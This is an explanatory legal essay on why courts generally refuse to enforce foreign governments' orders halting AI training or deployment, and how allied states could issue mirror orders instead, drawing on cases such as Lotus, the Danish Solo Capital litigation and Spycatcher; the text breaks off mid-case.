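# Why courts do not enforce foreign AI stop orders, and how allies can mirror them

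## What a stop order is and when a foreign court is asked to enforce it

A stop order is a government command to stop training, running or offering an AI system. The US Commerce Department issued a limited one in June 2026, when it told the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Within the state that issues it (the issuing state), a stop order works much like other regulation. Officials deliver it, and if the company ignores it, they can impose the penalties the law provides, such as fines or the seizure of equipment.

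AI development often crosses borders. A company may have its head office in one state and its data centre in another, with a competitor in a third. The issuing state may then need to stop people, companies or computers in another state, the receiving state. It could ask a court there to enforce the stop order, but courts in most countries refuse such requests. *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP (in special administration) and others* (Lloyd-Jones, 2023), a UK Supreme Court judgment, cites the leading English textbook for an almost universal principle that one country's courts will not enforce another's penal and tax laws. The English version of the rule also covers "other public law", which includes stop orders. If the receiving state wants the same halt, its own government has to issue a mirror order, which imposes the halt under that state's law.

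### What the order can forbid

Training is the long computation that produces a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. A government can forbid training without restricting finished models. It can go further and forbid internal use, so that the developer's own engineers may no longer run a model they have already trained. A company may be getting a great deal of work out of a model even if it has never sold access to it. An order against public access cuts off only the customers. A government can also bypass the developer and forbid the supply of computing power. The data centre's owner must then obey the order, and may know very little about what the tenant is running.

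The choice matters because it determines who must act. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers a similar problem in export controls. A control on only the weights of a hosted model would cover the developer's employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. It would not cover ordinary customers, because they send their questions to the developer's servers and the weights never leave those servers.

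A stop order is even harder to apply to published weights. Once a developer has released them, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, and there is no single company that a government can order to stop. Maldonado therefore holds, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, that an off switch works fully only on closed models that a vendor hosts.

### Public law and private law

Public law covers a state's use of powers that private persons do not have, such as punishing, taxing and regulating. Private law covers what people and companies owe one another under contract, property and injury law. Courts routinely apply foreign private law. A judge in Paris may well apply New York law to a contract that it governs, and this is not generally seen as a surrender of French sovereignty. But courts rarely apply another state's criminal, administrative or tax law (Oxman, 2007, *Jurisdiction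 of States*).

A government's claim can fall on either side of this line. In the case before Lloyd-Jones, the Danish tax authority sued in London to recover about £1.44 billion in tax refunds. It alleged that the applicants had never owned the Danish shares or paid any tax on them. The court let the claim proceed because any victim of fraud may sue for deceit, and Denmark was not using a power that only states have. The court would have refused a claim for unpaid tax, even if the taxpayer had evaded it by fraud.

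The line between private and governmental claims is not always clear. Some competition laws let a private citizen bring the same kind of suit a government can, and Li (2022), in *Reconceiving Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*, notes that legal systems draw the line in different places. But a stop order is clearly governmental, because the government issuing it relies on its power to govern. A private person can sometimes get a court to halt someone else's activity, but has to show a right of their own, such as one under a contract.

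### Enforcement and recognition

Enforcement means that a court uses its own coercive power to make someone obey a foreign law or order. Recognition means that the court takes the law or order into account, as a fact or rule that bears on the dispute, without compelling anyone to obey it. Suppose an AI company stops serving a foreign customer because the company's home government has issued a stop order, and the customer sues in their own country for breach of contract. The court there may recognise the stop order by considering it to find out why the service ended, and perhaps whether the contract excuses it. If the government that issued the order asked the same court to shut down a local data centre, it would be asking for enforcement.

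English courts refuse both direct and indirect enforcement of a foreign state's public law. Enforcement is direct when the state relies openly on its own rule, and indirect when a claim looks private in form but would in substance carry out the state's public law. Lloyd-Jones's reason is that collecting a foreign tax extends the sovereign power that imposed it into another state's territory, which is at odds with the independence of states unless a treaty provides for it. A competing explanation, still in favour in the United States, is that a ruling on foreign tax law might embarrass the court's own government. Lloyd-Jones was unpersuaded because English judges already criticise foreign governments in asylum and extradition cases.

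### The power to make rules and the power to compel

International law uses the same idea of territory, and the standard authority for it is a case about a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* and the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* collided on the high seas. The collier sank and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and a court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds. France protested that only French courts could try him. The two governments took the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, which ruled for Turkey in 1927. According to *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore*, the judges split six to six and the President's casting vote decided the case.

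The judgment distinguishes between enforcing laws and making them. A state may not exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. The right to use compulsion, which lawyers call enforcement jurisdiction, therefore ends at the border unless the other state consents. The right to make rules extends further, because a state may, from its own territory, apply its laws to things people did abroad. The court thought that international law left states "a wide measure of discretion" in doing so. Turkish law could cover the collision on the high seas wherever the *Lotus* went next, but the police could arrest Demons only because his ship put in at Constantinople.

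Ninety-nine years after *Lotus*, its limit on compulsion is uncontroversial, but the wide discretion it gave states to make rules has drawn heavy criticism. Li reports that most scholars now expect a state to show a genuine link with the conduct it regulates. Territory and nationality are the usual links. The American Law Institute's restatement of US foreign relations law, which H2O's *Territorial Principle* reproduces in part, also accepts regulation of conduct that has a substantial effect within the state's territory. A government that feared a dangerous model abroad would probably rely on effects. It could expect objections, because the effects in *Lotus* were physical and Oxman says most of the later controversy concerns economic effects.

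The line between making a rule and enforcing it is not always clear. One can see a fine on a foreign company as enforcement, or as just another rule until somebody seizes the company's property. Governments have protested when another state merely passed a statute or delivered a summons, because these acts carry a threat of force. This uncertainty makes little practical difference, because a government can address a stop order to anyone in the world but needs a person or property within reach to collect a fine or cut the power.

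### One halt in four states

This example uses four invented states, A, B, C and D. State A orders a halt to training and running a certain class of AI model. One developer of these models has its parent company in A. Its subsidiary, a separate company under B's law, runs a data centre in B. The parent also rents computers in C from a locally owned cloud company that does no other business with A. In D, an unrelated rival is training a similar model, and neither the rival nor its managers have any property in A. All the models are closed, and their weights are stored only on these companies' machines.

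| Where | Who must act | What A can do | What the local government can do, if its law allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The parent | Compel it directly | A is the local government |
| B | The subsidiary | Compel the parent to instruct it | Compel the subsidiary and seize its machines |
| C | The parent as tenant, or the cloud company as owner | Compel the parent to stop its own work there | Compel the cloud company to disconnect the machines |
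| D | The rival | Make a rule that covers it, with no means to compel it | Compel the rival |

In B, the result depends on the parent company. A may not send officers into the data centre, but it can order the parent to have the work there stopped and punish it if the work continues. The United States has long used this kind of leverage in economic sanctions. A 2012 rule bars foreign companies that Americans own or control from dealing with Iran, and it penalises only the American parent. Li argues that such a rule differs only in wording from one that makes a parent answerable for its subsidiaries' conduct, and that its status under international law is unsettled.

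B's courts may obstruct the order. In the 1960s the US Treasury ordered the American parent of Fruehauf, a French company, to stop Fruehauf from carrying out a contract for goods bound for China. Fruehauf's French minority directors sued in France, and the court sided with them, giving weight to the 600 jobs at stake. In 1982 President Reagan barred American companies' European subsidiaries from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. One subsidiary, Sensor Nederland, did not perform its contract, and a Dutch court ruled against it that year, holding that the American rule broke international law. Some states have also passed blocking statutes, which forbid their nationals to help enforce foreign laws.

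Li's account of the Iran sanctions suggests that whether an ally would resist in this way depends largely on whether the two governments want the same thing. The European Union did not protest in 2012, when its own sanctions largely matched the American ones. It objected to the same rules after the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and European companies stood to lose business. Governments do not always protest, even when their policies clash. In 2014 an American-owned Dutch travel company paid almost $6 million over breaches of the US embargo on Cuba, and neither the Dutch nor the French government objected. If B shares A's fears about the model, a command to the parent company will probably be enough.

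Either the parent or the cloud company could stop the work in C. The parent's engineers start and stop their computations over the network, so A can make the parent stop them without anyone in C having to act. A has a problem when it wants the cloud company itself to act, either by disconnecting the machines because the parent is defying the order, or by no longer renting computers to anyone for training. The cloud company doesn't have to obey A, and all it has to lose there is a customer.

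A may be able to justify a statute that covers the rival in D by pointing to the effects that the rival's model would have in A. But without D's consent, A may not enforce that statute in D by arresting anyone, restraining property or performing any other governmental act there. Maldonado sees the same difficulty for the United States with developers outside its jurisdiction, and suggests that it may need sanctions or other remedies under international law. The position changes if the rival opens a bank account in A or its chief engineer flies in for a conference, because A then has property or a person within its own territory, as Turkey did once Demons came ashore.

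### Where A has no hold

A needs a foreign court only when the person who must act is beyond its reach and nobody within its reach can make that person act. This is true of the rival in D, and of the cloud company in C if the parent will not or cannot stop the work itself. It can also become true of the subsidiary in B if its managers refuse instructions from head office. The parent might then sue in B as a shareholder to have them replaced. That would look like an ordinary private claim, but a judge there could well wonder whether A's government was the real claimant.

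In these cases A has three options. It can work through the companies it does control, though the halt will reach only as far as their ownership and contracts. It can ask a court in the other state to enforce its order, though it should expect a refusal unless a treaty provides for enforcement. Or it can try to persuade the other government to issue a mirror order, which the cloud company or the rival would have to obey because it came from their own state.

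## The common-law test for a claim that enforces foreign public law

If A asked a common-law court to enforce its stop order, it would run into the rule against enforcing foreign public law. Common-law countries include England, Ireland, the United States, Australia and most of Canada. The rule grew out of smuggling cases. In 1734 an English court upheld a transaction that broke Portugal's export laws, and Lord Hardwicke explained that any other ruling would lose Britain a valuable trade. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit traced the rule to cases like this one in *Attorney General of Canada v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Holdings* (2001), which concerned smuggled cigarettes.

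Lawyers still quote Lord Mansfield's remark in *Holman v Johnson* (1775) that "no country ever takes notice of the revenue laws of another". A merchant in Dunkirk had sold tea to a buyer who, as the merchant knew, meant to smuggle it into England. The buyer didn't pay, and argued that an English court should not help the seller. Lord Mansfield found for the merchant, whose sale was lawful in France. He did not need the remark to decide the case, since the taxes the buyer hoped to evade were English. But the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, quoted it more than two centuries later in a suit against tobacco companies over foreign taxes.

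### From taxes to other public law

The rule on criminal law developed separately. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another," but he did not say which laws count as penal. Courts later had to decide that question in a dispute over a loan. In June 1880 Collis Huntington lent $100,000 to a New York company. Two weeks later one of its directors, Henry Attrill, swore that investors had paid in all of its $700,000 capital, when they had paid nothing. A New York statute made directors who signed such a false certificate liable for the company's debts, and Huntington won a judgment for $100,240. By then Attrill lived in Canada and had put shares in a Baltimore gas company in trust for his family. Huntington sued in both Canada and Maryland, and in both he faced the objection that the New York statute was penal.

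In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court rejected that objection. The test is whether the law's purpose is to punish an offence against the public or to give a remedy to the person harmed, and Huntington was a creditor collecting his own debt. The Privy Council in London, which heard the Canadian half of the dispute, had reached the same view earlier that year in its own *Huntington v Attrill* (reported in 1893). Lord Watson defined penal laws to include all breaches of public law punishable by "pecuniary mulct [a fine] or otherwise" at the request of the government or someone representing the public. That definition covers the fines a company would owe for ignoring a stop order.

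An earlier American case is closer still to a regulator's claim. Wisconsin had won a judgment in its own courts against an out-of-state insurance company that did business there without filing a yearly financial statement. In 1888 the US Supreme Court refused to help Wisconsin collect. Nobody had suffered a private injury, and the whole penalty would have gone to the state.

The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, settled in *Government of India v Taylor* (1955) that English courts do not enforce foreign tax claims. India had claimed tax in the liquidation of an English company that used to supply electricity in Delhi. Viscount Simonds was surprised that anyone thought an English court would hear such a suit. The textbook *Dicey, Morris & Collins* now combines the tax rule with related ones in its Rule 20, which bars actions to enforce "a penal, revenue or other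 public law of a foreign State". English law decides which foreign laws fall into those categories, so A could not get round the rule by labelling its stop order a civil measure.

### The Danish tax case

The UK Supreme Court examined Rule 20 at length in November 2023, in the Danish tax authority's suit against Sanjay Shah and his companies. Denmark withholds 27% of the dividends that Danish companies pay to foreign shareholders, some of whom can reclaim some or all of it under tax treaties. Shah founded Solo Capital, a London firm that held investments for clients. American pension plans and companies registered in Labuan, a Malaysian financial centre, sent Denmark 4,590 refund applications through Solo Capital and related firms, with documents purporting to show that they owned Danish shares and had received dividends. Denmark paid out about 12.09 billion kroner (£1.44 billion) and later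 sued to recover it, alleging deceit and conspiracy.

Shah's side argued that this was tax enforcement in disguise. The trial judge, Andrew Baker, agreed and dismissed all the claims in 2021. The Court of Appeal reinstated them the next year, and all five Supreme Court judges who heard Shah's appeal agreed that the case could go to trial.

Lloyd-Jones, who wrote the judgment, dealt first with the revenue rule. He held that it applies only where a foreign state is trying, directly or indirectly, to recover tax that somebody still owes. No such tax was owed here, because the real shareholders had paid everything due and the applicants, according to Denmark, had never been taxpayers. He approved the Court of Appeal's comparison of the applicants to thieves who break into the tax authority's safe.

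He contrasted this with a case in which Britain's tax authority sued a Danish company, Sunico, over a conspiracy that had allegedly cost the authority about £40 million in VAT. The EU's Court of Justice treated that as a "civil and commercial" matter. Lloyd-Jones thought English law would bar a similar claim by a foreign government, because the fraudsters had evaded tax that was due.

Shah's lawyers also relied on the wider sovereign authority rule. They argued that Denmark had used powers of government throughout, by creating the tax, paying the refunds, and gathering evidence through agreements with other states. Lloyd-Jones regarded the tax system as background and the investigative powers as peripheral. He focused on the claim itself, which any private victim of fraud could have brought. American and Malaysian courts had already let parallel Danish suits go ahead on similar grounds.

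Denmark had won only the right to a trial, and it lost at trial. After 138 days of sittings and reading, the judge, Andrew Baker, dismissed every contested claim in the Commercial Court's *Skatteforvaltningen (the Danish Customs and Tax Administration) v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025). He found that none of the refund applications was valid under Danish tax law. But Denmark had sued as a victim of deceit, so it had to prove that the false statements it complained of had misled it, and he found that they had not. Its checks on refund claims were "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent". The Court of Appeal will hear Denmark's challenge from 9 to 16 March 2027, according to B.T.'s *Nyt i Sanjay Shah-sagen* (2026).

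A regulator can get into a foreign court by suing as an ordinary person would, but it must then prove what that person would have to prove. Showing that the defendant broke the regulator's own law may help very little.

### How a judge applies the test

A judge will first notice who is suing. Courts are wary of claims by a foreign government or someone acting for it, though Denmark's success on admissibility shows that a government can pass the test. The judge then has to identify the right that the claimant asserts and ask whether a private person could hold it. According to the jurist F. A. Mann, whom English courts have followed on this, a state can recover its property, sue on a contract, or claim damages for a collision with one of its ships. It cannot sue for penalties, customs duties or taxes, because those rights come from its special powers as a government.

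A claim for a private wrong can still be an attempt to enforce foreign public law. In March 2004 Zimbabwe arrested a group of men at Harare airport, which headed off a suspected coup in Equatorial Guinea. Equatorial Guinea's government believed that people in England were behind the plot and sued in London for conspiracy and the intentional infliction of harm, as *The Non-Justiciability of Foreign Sovereign Claims* recounts. Both are private wrongs, but the Court of Appeal refused to hear the claims in *Mbasogo, President of the State of Equatorial Guinea and Another v Logo* (2006). It asked whether the claimant, by suing, was exercising or asserting a sovereign right, and decided that a state protecting its national security was doing so.

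The claimant may also be a private party acting for a government. In *Peter Buchanan Limited and Macharg v McVey*, a director had stripped a Scottish company of its assets, paid every creditor except the tax authority, and moved to Ireland with the rest of the money. The tax authority had the company wound up, and the liquidator, in effect its nominee, sued the director in Dublin. Although the claim was formally a company's attempt to recover its own money from a dishonest director, the Irish High Court dismissed it in 1950, and the Irish Supreme Court upheld the decision, because the suit's only purpose was to pay a foreign tax bill.

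Later judges have read that decision narrowly. In a 1986 case about a Spanish sherry business, Lord Mackay stressed that the Scottish tax in the earlier case was still unpaid and that all the money recovered, apart from expenses, would have gone towards it. He rejected the broader idea that a claim must fail whenever a foreign government instigates it and will use the proceeds for public purposes.

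### Why courts refuse

Lloyd-Jones found both explanations of the rule, the independence of states and the risk of embarrassing governments, in the Indian tax case. The embarrassment argument comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who made it in *Moore v Mitchell* (1929), after an Indiana county treasurer had sued in New York for unpaid taxes. A court may always reject an outside law that offends its own state's settled policy. To apply that test to a tax law, it would have to decide whether another government's measures were acceptable, and Hand thought judges should not do this. The Irish judge in *Buchanan* adopted the argument, reasoning that some foreign taxes might be outrageous and that it would be unwise for courts to choose which foreign taxes to enforce, so "Safety lies only in universal rejection."

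Lloyd-Jones prefers the sovereignty explanation partly because it limits the rule. Where no tax is due, no foreign state is asserting its taxing power abroad, so the court has no reason to refuse the claim. Fear of embarrassment would limit the rule less, since it could arise in almost any case that involves a foreign government.

American courts give weight to sovereignty too, but they have kept Hand's argument and added one about the separation of powers. Canada alleged that after it doubled its cigarette taxes in 1991, companies in the R.J. Reynolds group exported cigarettes to the United States and sold them to smugglers, who took them back into Canada. It sued in New York for the lost taxes and the cost of policing the smuggling, under a racketeering statute that gives victims triple damages. The Second Circuit rejected both claims by two votes to one. It asked how Americans would react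 if another country wanted help enforcing a tax designed to make US newspapers very expensive there. It held that decisions of that kind belong to the president and Congress. *Foreign Public Law and the Colour of Comity* (Walker 2003) attributes the difference between American and Canadian law on this point to different ideas of how the branches of government relate to one another.

The explanation a court adopts could affect how it treats a stop order. An English judge who follows Lloyd-Jones has little reason to ask whether the British government agrees with A, because the order would still be an exercise of A's power in England. In the United States, the executive's support may carry more weight. In *Pasquantino v. United States* (2005), the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of men who had smuggled liquor into Canada to avoid Canadian taxes. One reason it gave was that the US government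 had brought the prosecution, so the judges were unlikely to upset foreign policy. But the prosecutors were using an American fraud statute, and Canada was not the claimant.

Much the same had happened in the cigarette smuggling case. A Reynolds company pleaded guilty in the United States in 1998 to an offence connected with the smuggling, three years before Canada lost its civil appeal. American officials could punish the scheme under American law, even though American judges would not let Canada sue over it. A mirror order would likewise let an ally's officials act under their own law when its courts would not enforce the foreign stop order.

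### When a regulator asks for an injunction

Suppose that C, where the locally owned cloud company has its data centre, is England. A's regulator asks the High Court for an injunction, a court order that would require the company to disconnect the machines. A state is suing under a right created by its own stop-order law. No private person has a general right to halt a stranger's computations because they might endanger the public. The regulator is openly seeking enforcement, so the judge would not need to look behind the form of the claim. It would not help that the regulator wants no money, because *Dicey, Morris & Collins* defines direct enforcement to include a suit for money, property "or other relief".

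The regulator might do better to plead a private wrong than to rely on its order. The Emperor of Austria did this in 1861, when he obtained an injunction in London against the exiled Hungarian leader Lajos Kossuth, who was having banknotes printed there for a future independent Hungary. The court acted to protect property from the influx of notes, not to protect the emperor's rule. A might similarly claim that a model threatened its power stations or hospitals. It would then have to prove, under English law, that the cloud company was about to commit a wrong against that property. That would be hard to prove about a model that is still in training and whose abilities nobody has measured. A stop order is useful partly because it lets a government act before it has such proof.

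A might instead be able to sue on a contract, if it had made the developer or the cloud company promise to stop work on request, perhaps in exchange for a government grant. Mann's examples suggest that a court would hear an ordinary contract claim. But a judge may decide that the contract is regulation in another form. The British government relied on a former intelligence officer's duties to it when it sued in Australia over his memoir, *Spycatcher*, and still lost.

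Some Court of Appeal decisions also suggest that a claim based on a sovereign right may go ahead if excluding it would be against public policy. Denmark raised this as a fallback, and Lloyd-Jones found no need to rule on it. Both sides accepted that any such exception would not cover taxes. A regulator that feared a catastrophe could make a stronger public policy argument than most claimants, but it would be asking a trial judge to rely on an exception that the Supreme Court has not defined.

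### When a receiver or contractor sues instead

A's regulator might have a receiver appointed to take charge of the company's property on a court's or regulator's behalf. The receiver could then sue abroad in the company's name to get control of its servers. *Buchanan* is the obvious obstacle, and Irish courts still apply it. William Fry's *Application was Indirect Attempt to Enforce Foreign Revenue Debt* describes a recent case. An Irish company paid almost €56 million to its sole shareholder in Cyprus, then received an Australian tax bill of more than A$29 million that it could not pay. Its liquidator asked the High Court in Dublin to reverse the payment. The court dismissed the application because the money would have gone to the Australian tax authority. The liquidator cited an international convention on tax assistance, but Ireland had opted out of the part on collecting other states'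 taxes.

A receiver whose only job was to carry out the stop order would probably lose in the same way. A receiver who also represented people with their own interests, such as creditors who want the company's hardware sold, would have a better chance. English courts have become more relaxed about foreign taxes in insolvency cases. Anderson (2015), in *Foreign Revenue Laws*, writes that Lord Mansfield's remark has lost much of its force in English insolvency law but remains potent in some other countries, and gives an Australian example.

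The Spanish sherry case suggests a more drastic method. In 1983 Spain nationalised the Rumasa business group, and one of its companies, Williams & Humbert, then sued in England over its trade marks. The House of Lords rejected the defendants' argument that this was an attempt to enforce the nationalisation. Spain had completed the takeover at home, so Lord Templeman saw "nothing left to enforce", and an English court would accept the consequences. By the same reasoning, A's government could take over the parent company within its own borders and, as the new owner, replace the managers of the subsidiary in B. A court in B might still object that the real aim was to carry out the stop order, which, unlike the Spanish takeover, would not yet be complete. Lord Mackay refused to disqualify claims merely because a government is behind them, which favours A, though he was not dealing with an order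 to do something abroad. The method would not work against the rival in D, because A owns no shares in it and cannot seize it.

A contractor's position depends on whether it has a right of its own against the defendant. If A's regulator hires a firm to inspect and shut down machines in C, the firm's contract is with the regulator, and the cloud company owes it nothing. A leasing company that owns the chips is in a better position, because its lease may allow it to take them back if the user breaks A's law. It can sue to protect its own property even though the regulator would welcome the result.

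Judges will still look for the interest behind a claim. Maitland Chambers' *JSC BTA Bank v Mukhtar Ablyazov & Ors* (2011) summarises a dispute in which a Kazakh bank accused its former chairman of misappropriating its funds. He argued that the bank's claims were politically motivated and indirectly enforced foreign public law. The court considered whether the central interest behind the claims was governmental. The bank later won very large judgments against him in London.

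### When a cloud company cites the order

A court is more likely to give effect to a stop order when a company relies on it as a defence, for example when a customer in England sues a cloud company for cutting off the customer's service because of A's order. The judge can then recognise the order without enforcing it. *Dicey, Morris & Collins* treats a defence as indirect enforcement if its purpose is to assert the foreign state's right, but a defence raised by a company to protect its own money is unlikely to count.

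The company can still lose after a court recognises the foreign law. For contracts governed by English law, the leading case is *Ralli Bros v Compañía Naviera Sota y Aznar* (1920), which excuses a party from doing what has become illegal in the place where the contract requires it to be done. English charterers had hired a Spanish ship to carry jute from Calcutta to Barcelona, with part of the freight payable there on arrival. Before the ship arrived, Spain capped the freight on jute at less than the agreed price. The Court of Appeal held that the charterers did not have to pay the excess, because the contract required payment in Spain, where it was now illegal.

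Whether a cloud company is excused therefore depends largely on where the machines are. If the contract requires it to run computations in A, and A prohibits them, *Ralli Bros* should excuse it. If it can perform the contract entirely in C, A's prohibition is no excuse under that case, even if A is the company's home state and threatens to punish it. Bankers Trust, an American bank, was in this position in 1986, when President Reagan froze Libyan assets held by US banks, including their overseas branches. The Libyan Arab Foreign Bank demanded about $131 million from its account with Bankers Trust in London. The English High Court ordered Bankers Trust to pay because English law governed the account and the bank could make the payment without doing anything in the United States.

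When drafting a contract, a company can protect itself by choosing A's law to govern it, or by including a clause that lets the company suspend service whenever a government with power over it orders a suspension. Without either protection, the company may have to choose between a fine in A and damages in England.

A different rule applies to contracts designed to evade an order. In *Regazzoni v K.C. Sethia* (1957), a seller had agreed to deliver jute bags to Genoa. Both parties knew that the bags would have to come from India and that the buyer meant to send them on to South Africa, which Indian law prohibited. The seller backed out and the buyer sued. The House of Lords rejected his claim because the parties had intended to break the law of a friendly country within that country. Viscount Simonds distinguished this from Lord Mansfield's old remark, since a court may decline to enforce a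 foreign state's laws and also decline to enforce a bargain to break them.

If an engineer in A agreed to smuggle a model's weights out of the country after a stop order, an English court would therefore be unlikely to make the buyer pay. But an agreement to train a new model in D can be carried out without anyone doing anything unlawful in A, so the court would have no reason under *Regazzoni* to refuse to enforce it, however strongly A objects.

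### Foreign judgments that are not for money

A might first obtain an injunction from its own courts and then ask an English court to enforce it. It would then face a second obstacle, unrelated to public law. The common law traditionally treats a foreign judgment as a debt that the loser owes the winner, and a debt must be a definite sum. Even a private claimant who has won an injunction abroad therefore cannot normally have it enforced in England this way, and usually has to sue again.

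Together, the two obstacles block both an injunction to stop training, which is not for a fixed sum, and a fine for continuing to train, which is for a fixed sum but is a penalty. Getting a judgment for the fine does not remove the second obstacle, because a court can look through the judgment to the claim on which it rests, as the US Supreme Court explained with reference to the Wisconsin case.

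Canada has loosened the fixed-sum rule. In *Pro Swing Inc. v. Elta Golf Inc.* (2006), an Ohio company that made Trident golf clubs had accused an Ontario company of selling clubs under confusingly similar names. An Ohio court turned their settlement into an order and later found the Ontario company in contempt for breaking it. All seven judges of the Supreme Court of Canada agreed that Canadian courts could enforce foreign judgments that were not for money, but a majority of four to three refused to enforce the Ohio judgments.

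The majority regarded contempt as close to a criminal matter, so the contempt order fell within the old bar on enforcing foreign penal laws. The settlement order was defective because it did not clearly cover sales outside the United States. Justice Deschamps, writing for the majority, listed points a court should consider before it enforces such an order, including whether the terms are clear and specific, whether the order affects third parties, and how much work enforcement would create for Canadian courts.

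A stop order would have trouble meeting several of these even if it were a private matter. A judge might have to decide whether a new computation counted as "training", and other tenants could lose service if the data centre shut down. A larger difficulty is that *Pro Swing* was a trade mark dispute between two companies. The court relaxed the requirement of a fixed sum but kept the bar on penal orders, so a Canadian judge considering A's injunction would still have to ask whose right it enforced.

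## Whether courts make an exception for allies

Even if A and C are close allies with the same fears about the same model, C's courts could still treat A's stop order as they would a rival's, because the rule against enforcing foreign public law has no settled exception for allies. The British government learned this in the 1980s, when it sued in several friendly places to stop the publication of one book.

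### The *Spycatcher* cases

Peter Wright worked for MI5, Britain's domestic security service, until 1976 and then retired to Tasmania. His memoir, *Spycatcher*, alleged that MI5 officers had plotted against Harold Wilson's government and that a former head or deputy head of the service had been a Soviet agent. In 1985 Britain's Attorney General sued Wright and his Australian publisher in New South Wales.

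*The Spycatcher Saga*, a 1990 law journal article, recounts how Britain lost in all three Australian courts that heard the case. The trial judge thought the book could not harm Britain because so much of its material was already public. The New South Wales Court of Appeal rejected Britain's appeal by two to one on 24 September 1987. Justice Kirby held that Britain was trying to enforce its own law of official secrecy. Justice McHugh objected that Britain could win only if the court found that publication would damage Britain, and he did not think an Australian court should rule on another country's public interest. Chief Justice Street dissented. He agreed that a foreign government could not ordinarily bring such a claim, but he would have allowed this one because the Australian government supported it, believing that disclosure would harm Australia too.

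The book went on sale in Australia that October. On 2 June 1988 all seven judges of the High Court of Australia refused an injunction. Six of them held that a court will not enforce a foreign state's "governmental interests", meaning interests that arise from powers peculiar to government. Wright's duty of secrecy looked like any employee's, but Britain sued mainly to protect its security service, and therefore its defence. F. A. Mann thought this was a mistake. In his view, Wright owed an ordinary employee's duty, and his employer happened to be the Crown.

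The High Court also considered an exception for friendly states and rejected it. Walker explains that the judges were concerned that if a less friendly state sued next, a court would have to decide how friendly it was, and the answer could embarrass Australia. Street's solution would have left that decision to ministers, but the High Court found it unacceptable for access to the courts to depend on the executive. Australia could still legislate to help friendly states.

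New Zealand's Court of Appeal had taken a different view in March 1988, when Britain sued a newspaper that had printed extracts. In *Attorney-General for the United Kingdom v Wellington Newspapers Ltd* (1988), the court's president, Sir Robin Cooke, wrote that it "would seem anachronistic" for courts to give up their power to protect a friendly state's security. He agreed with McHugh that a local judge could not decide what was good for Britain, but he did not think the judge had to. If New Zealand's own government supported the claim, the court could ask whether the information was confidential on its face and whether protecting it would go against New Zealand's public interest. The court still dismissed Britain's claim for damages and the newspaper's profits, and in April Britain asked it for permission to take the case to the Privy Council.

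Britain did better for a time in Hong Kong, but Hong Kong was then a British colony. A newspaper there printed its first extract on 26 July 1987. A judge granted an injunction on 1 August, and a second judge lifted it on 24 August. A September note by the Foreign Office's Hong Kong Department (1987) records that the Court of Appeal restored the injunction by two to one. Both sides accepted in the Hong Kong Court of Appeal (1987) that nothing Wright had alleged was still secret.

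Wright's book was no longer secret because it had gone on sale in the United States in mid-July 1987. American printers had produced 715,000 copies by the end of October, and anyone in Britain could order one. The British government did not try to stop the imports because it thought doing so was impracticable. English courts had barred two newspapers from printing Wright's material since the summer of 1986. They decided those cases under the ordinary law of confidence, since Britain was suing at home. On 30 July 1987 a majority of the House of Lords kept the injunctions in force until trial, despite the American edition.

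The House of Lords lifted the injunctions in October 1988. According to the law report, *A.-G. v. Guardian Newspapers (No. 2)* (1990), the judges held that worldwide publication had destroyed any secrecy they could protect. *The Sunday Times* had to hand over its profits from an extract it had printed two days before the American edition appeared. Lord Keith said that even Britain's most sensitive defence secrets might get no protection from the courts of friendly countries, and he suggested an agreement between allies.

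A stop order could fail in a similar way. If countries A, B and C halt work on a type of model and D does not, a rival developer in D can finish its own version. If it publishes the weights, the other three governments will have as much trouble keeping the model out as Britain had with the book.

Cooke's approach would help A less than it first appears. He would have let a friendly government sue, but Britain had a private right to assert, because Wright owed it a duty of confidence apart from any secrecy statute. The cloud company in C owes A no such duty. Street's reasoning would suit A better. He accepted that Britain's right was public and would have enforced it anyway, because Australia's government agreed. But he was in the minority, and the High Court rejected his reasoning.

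### Claims that public policy favours

English judges have been more generous when a foreign law serves a purpose that Britain shares. In *Government of the Islamic Republic of Iran v The Barakat Galleries Ltd* (2007), Iran sued a London gallery for eighteen carved jars, bowls and cups, 4,000 to 5,000 years old, which it alleged had recently been dug up illegally in the Jiroft region. The trial judge thought, with some regret, that even if Iranian law made Iran the owner, an English court could not enforce that law because it was both penal and public.

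The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, mainly because Iran was suing as an owner, which a foreign state may do. Iranian law gave the state title to antiquities that nobody had yet found, so Iran had not confiscated them from anyone.

The judges added a second reason in case the first was wrong. They did not accept that English courts must refuse every claim under a foreign public law. Outside tax and penal law, earlier decisions had barred only claims that assert a sovereign right, and the judges thought the Australian test a useful way to identify these. In their view, refusing to hear a claim for looted antiquities would be contrary to public policy, because states broadly agree that they should help one another recover them. The judges cited several international agreements as evidence of what governments wanted, including a 1970 UNESCO convention that Britain had ratified, though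 none required the court to find for Iran.

A could try the same argument in C, but it would need to point to something like the antiquities agreements, and states have no comparable treaties on halting AI work. A joint declaration by A and C that each would support the other's halts might carry some weight, since the agreements in Iran's case did not bind the court either. However, A would be asserting a sovereign right, the one category outside tax and penal law where the Court of Appeal still ruled out enforcement. A would also be asking an English judge to close part of a business, whereas Iran wanted some objects back.

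The property argument could help with hardware. If A's officials seize a developer's chips and somebody then ships them to C, A can sue for their return. If the chips leave before anyone seizes them, A will probably fail, even if its law had already declared them forfeit. An English court rejected a claim of this kind in 1971, when the United States sought goods on a ship because their owners allegedly owed tax. American officials had served a notice claiming the goods but had never taken possession of them.

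### Regulators who recover money for victims

Foreign regulators have had more success when trying to return money to people who lost it. In the 1990s an American, Kenneth Taves, dishonestly charged more than 900,000 credit card accounts a total of over $47.5 million. A Californian court appointed a receiver, Robb Evans, under the US law on unfair trade practices. About $7.5 million had passed through a bank in Vanuatu into an account in Sydney, so Evans sued in New South Wales. The trial judge held that he was enforcing an American public law for an American agency.

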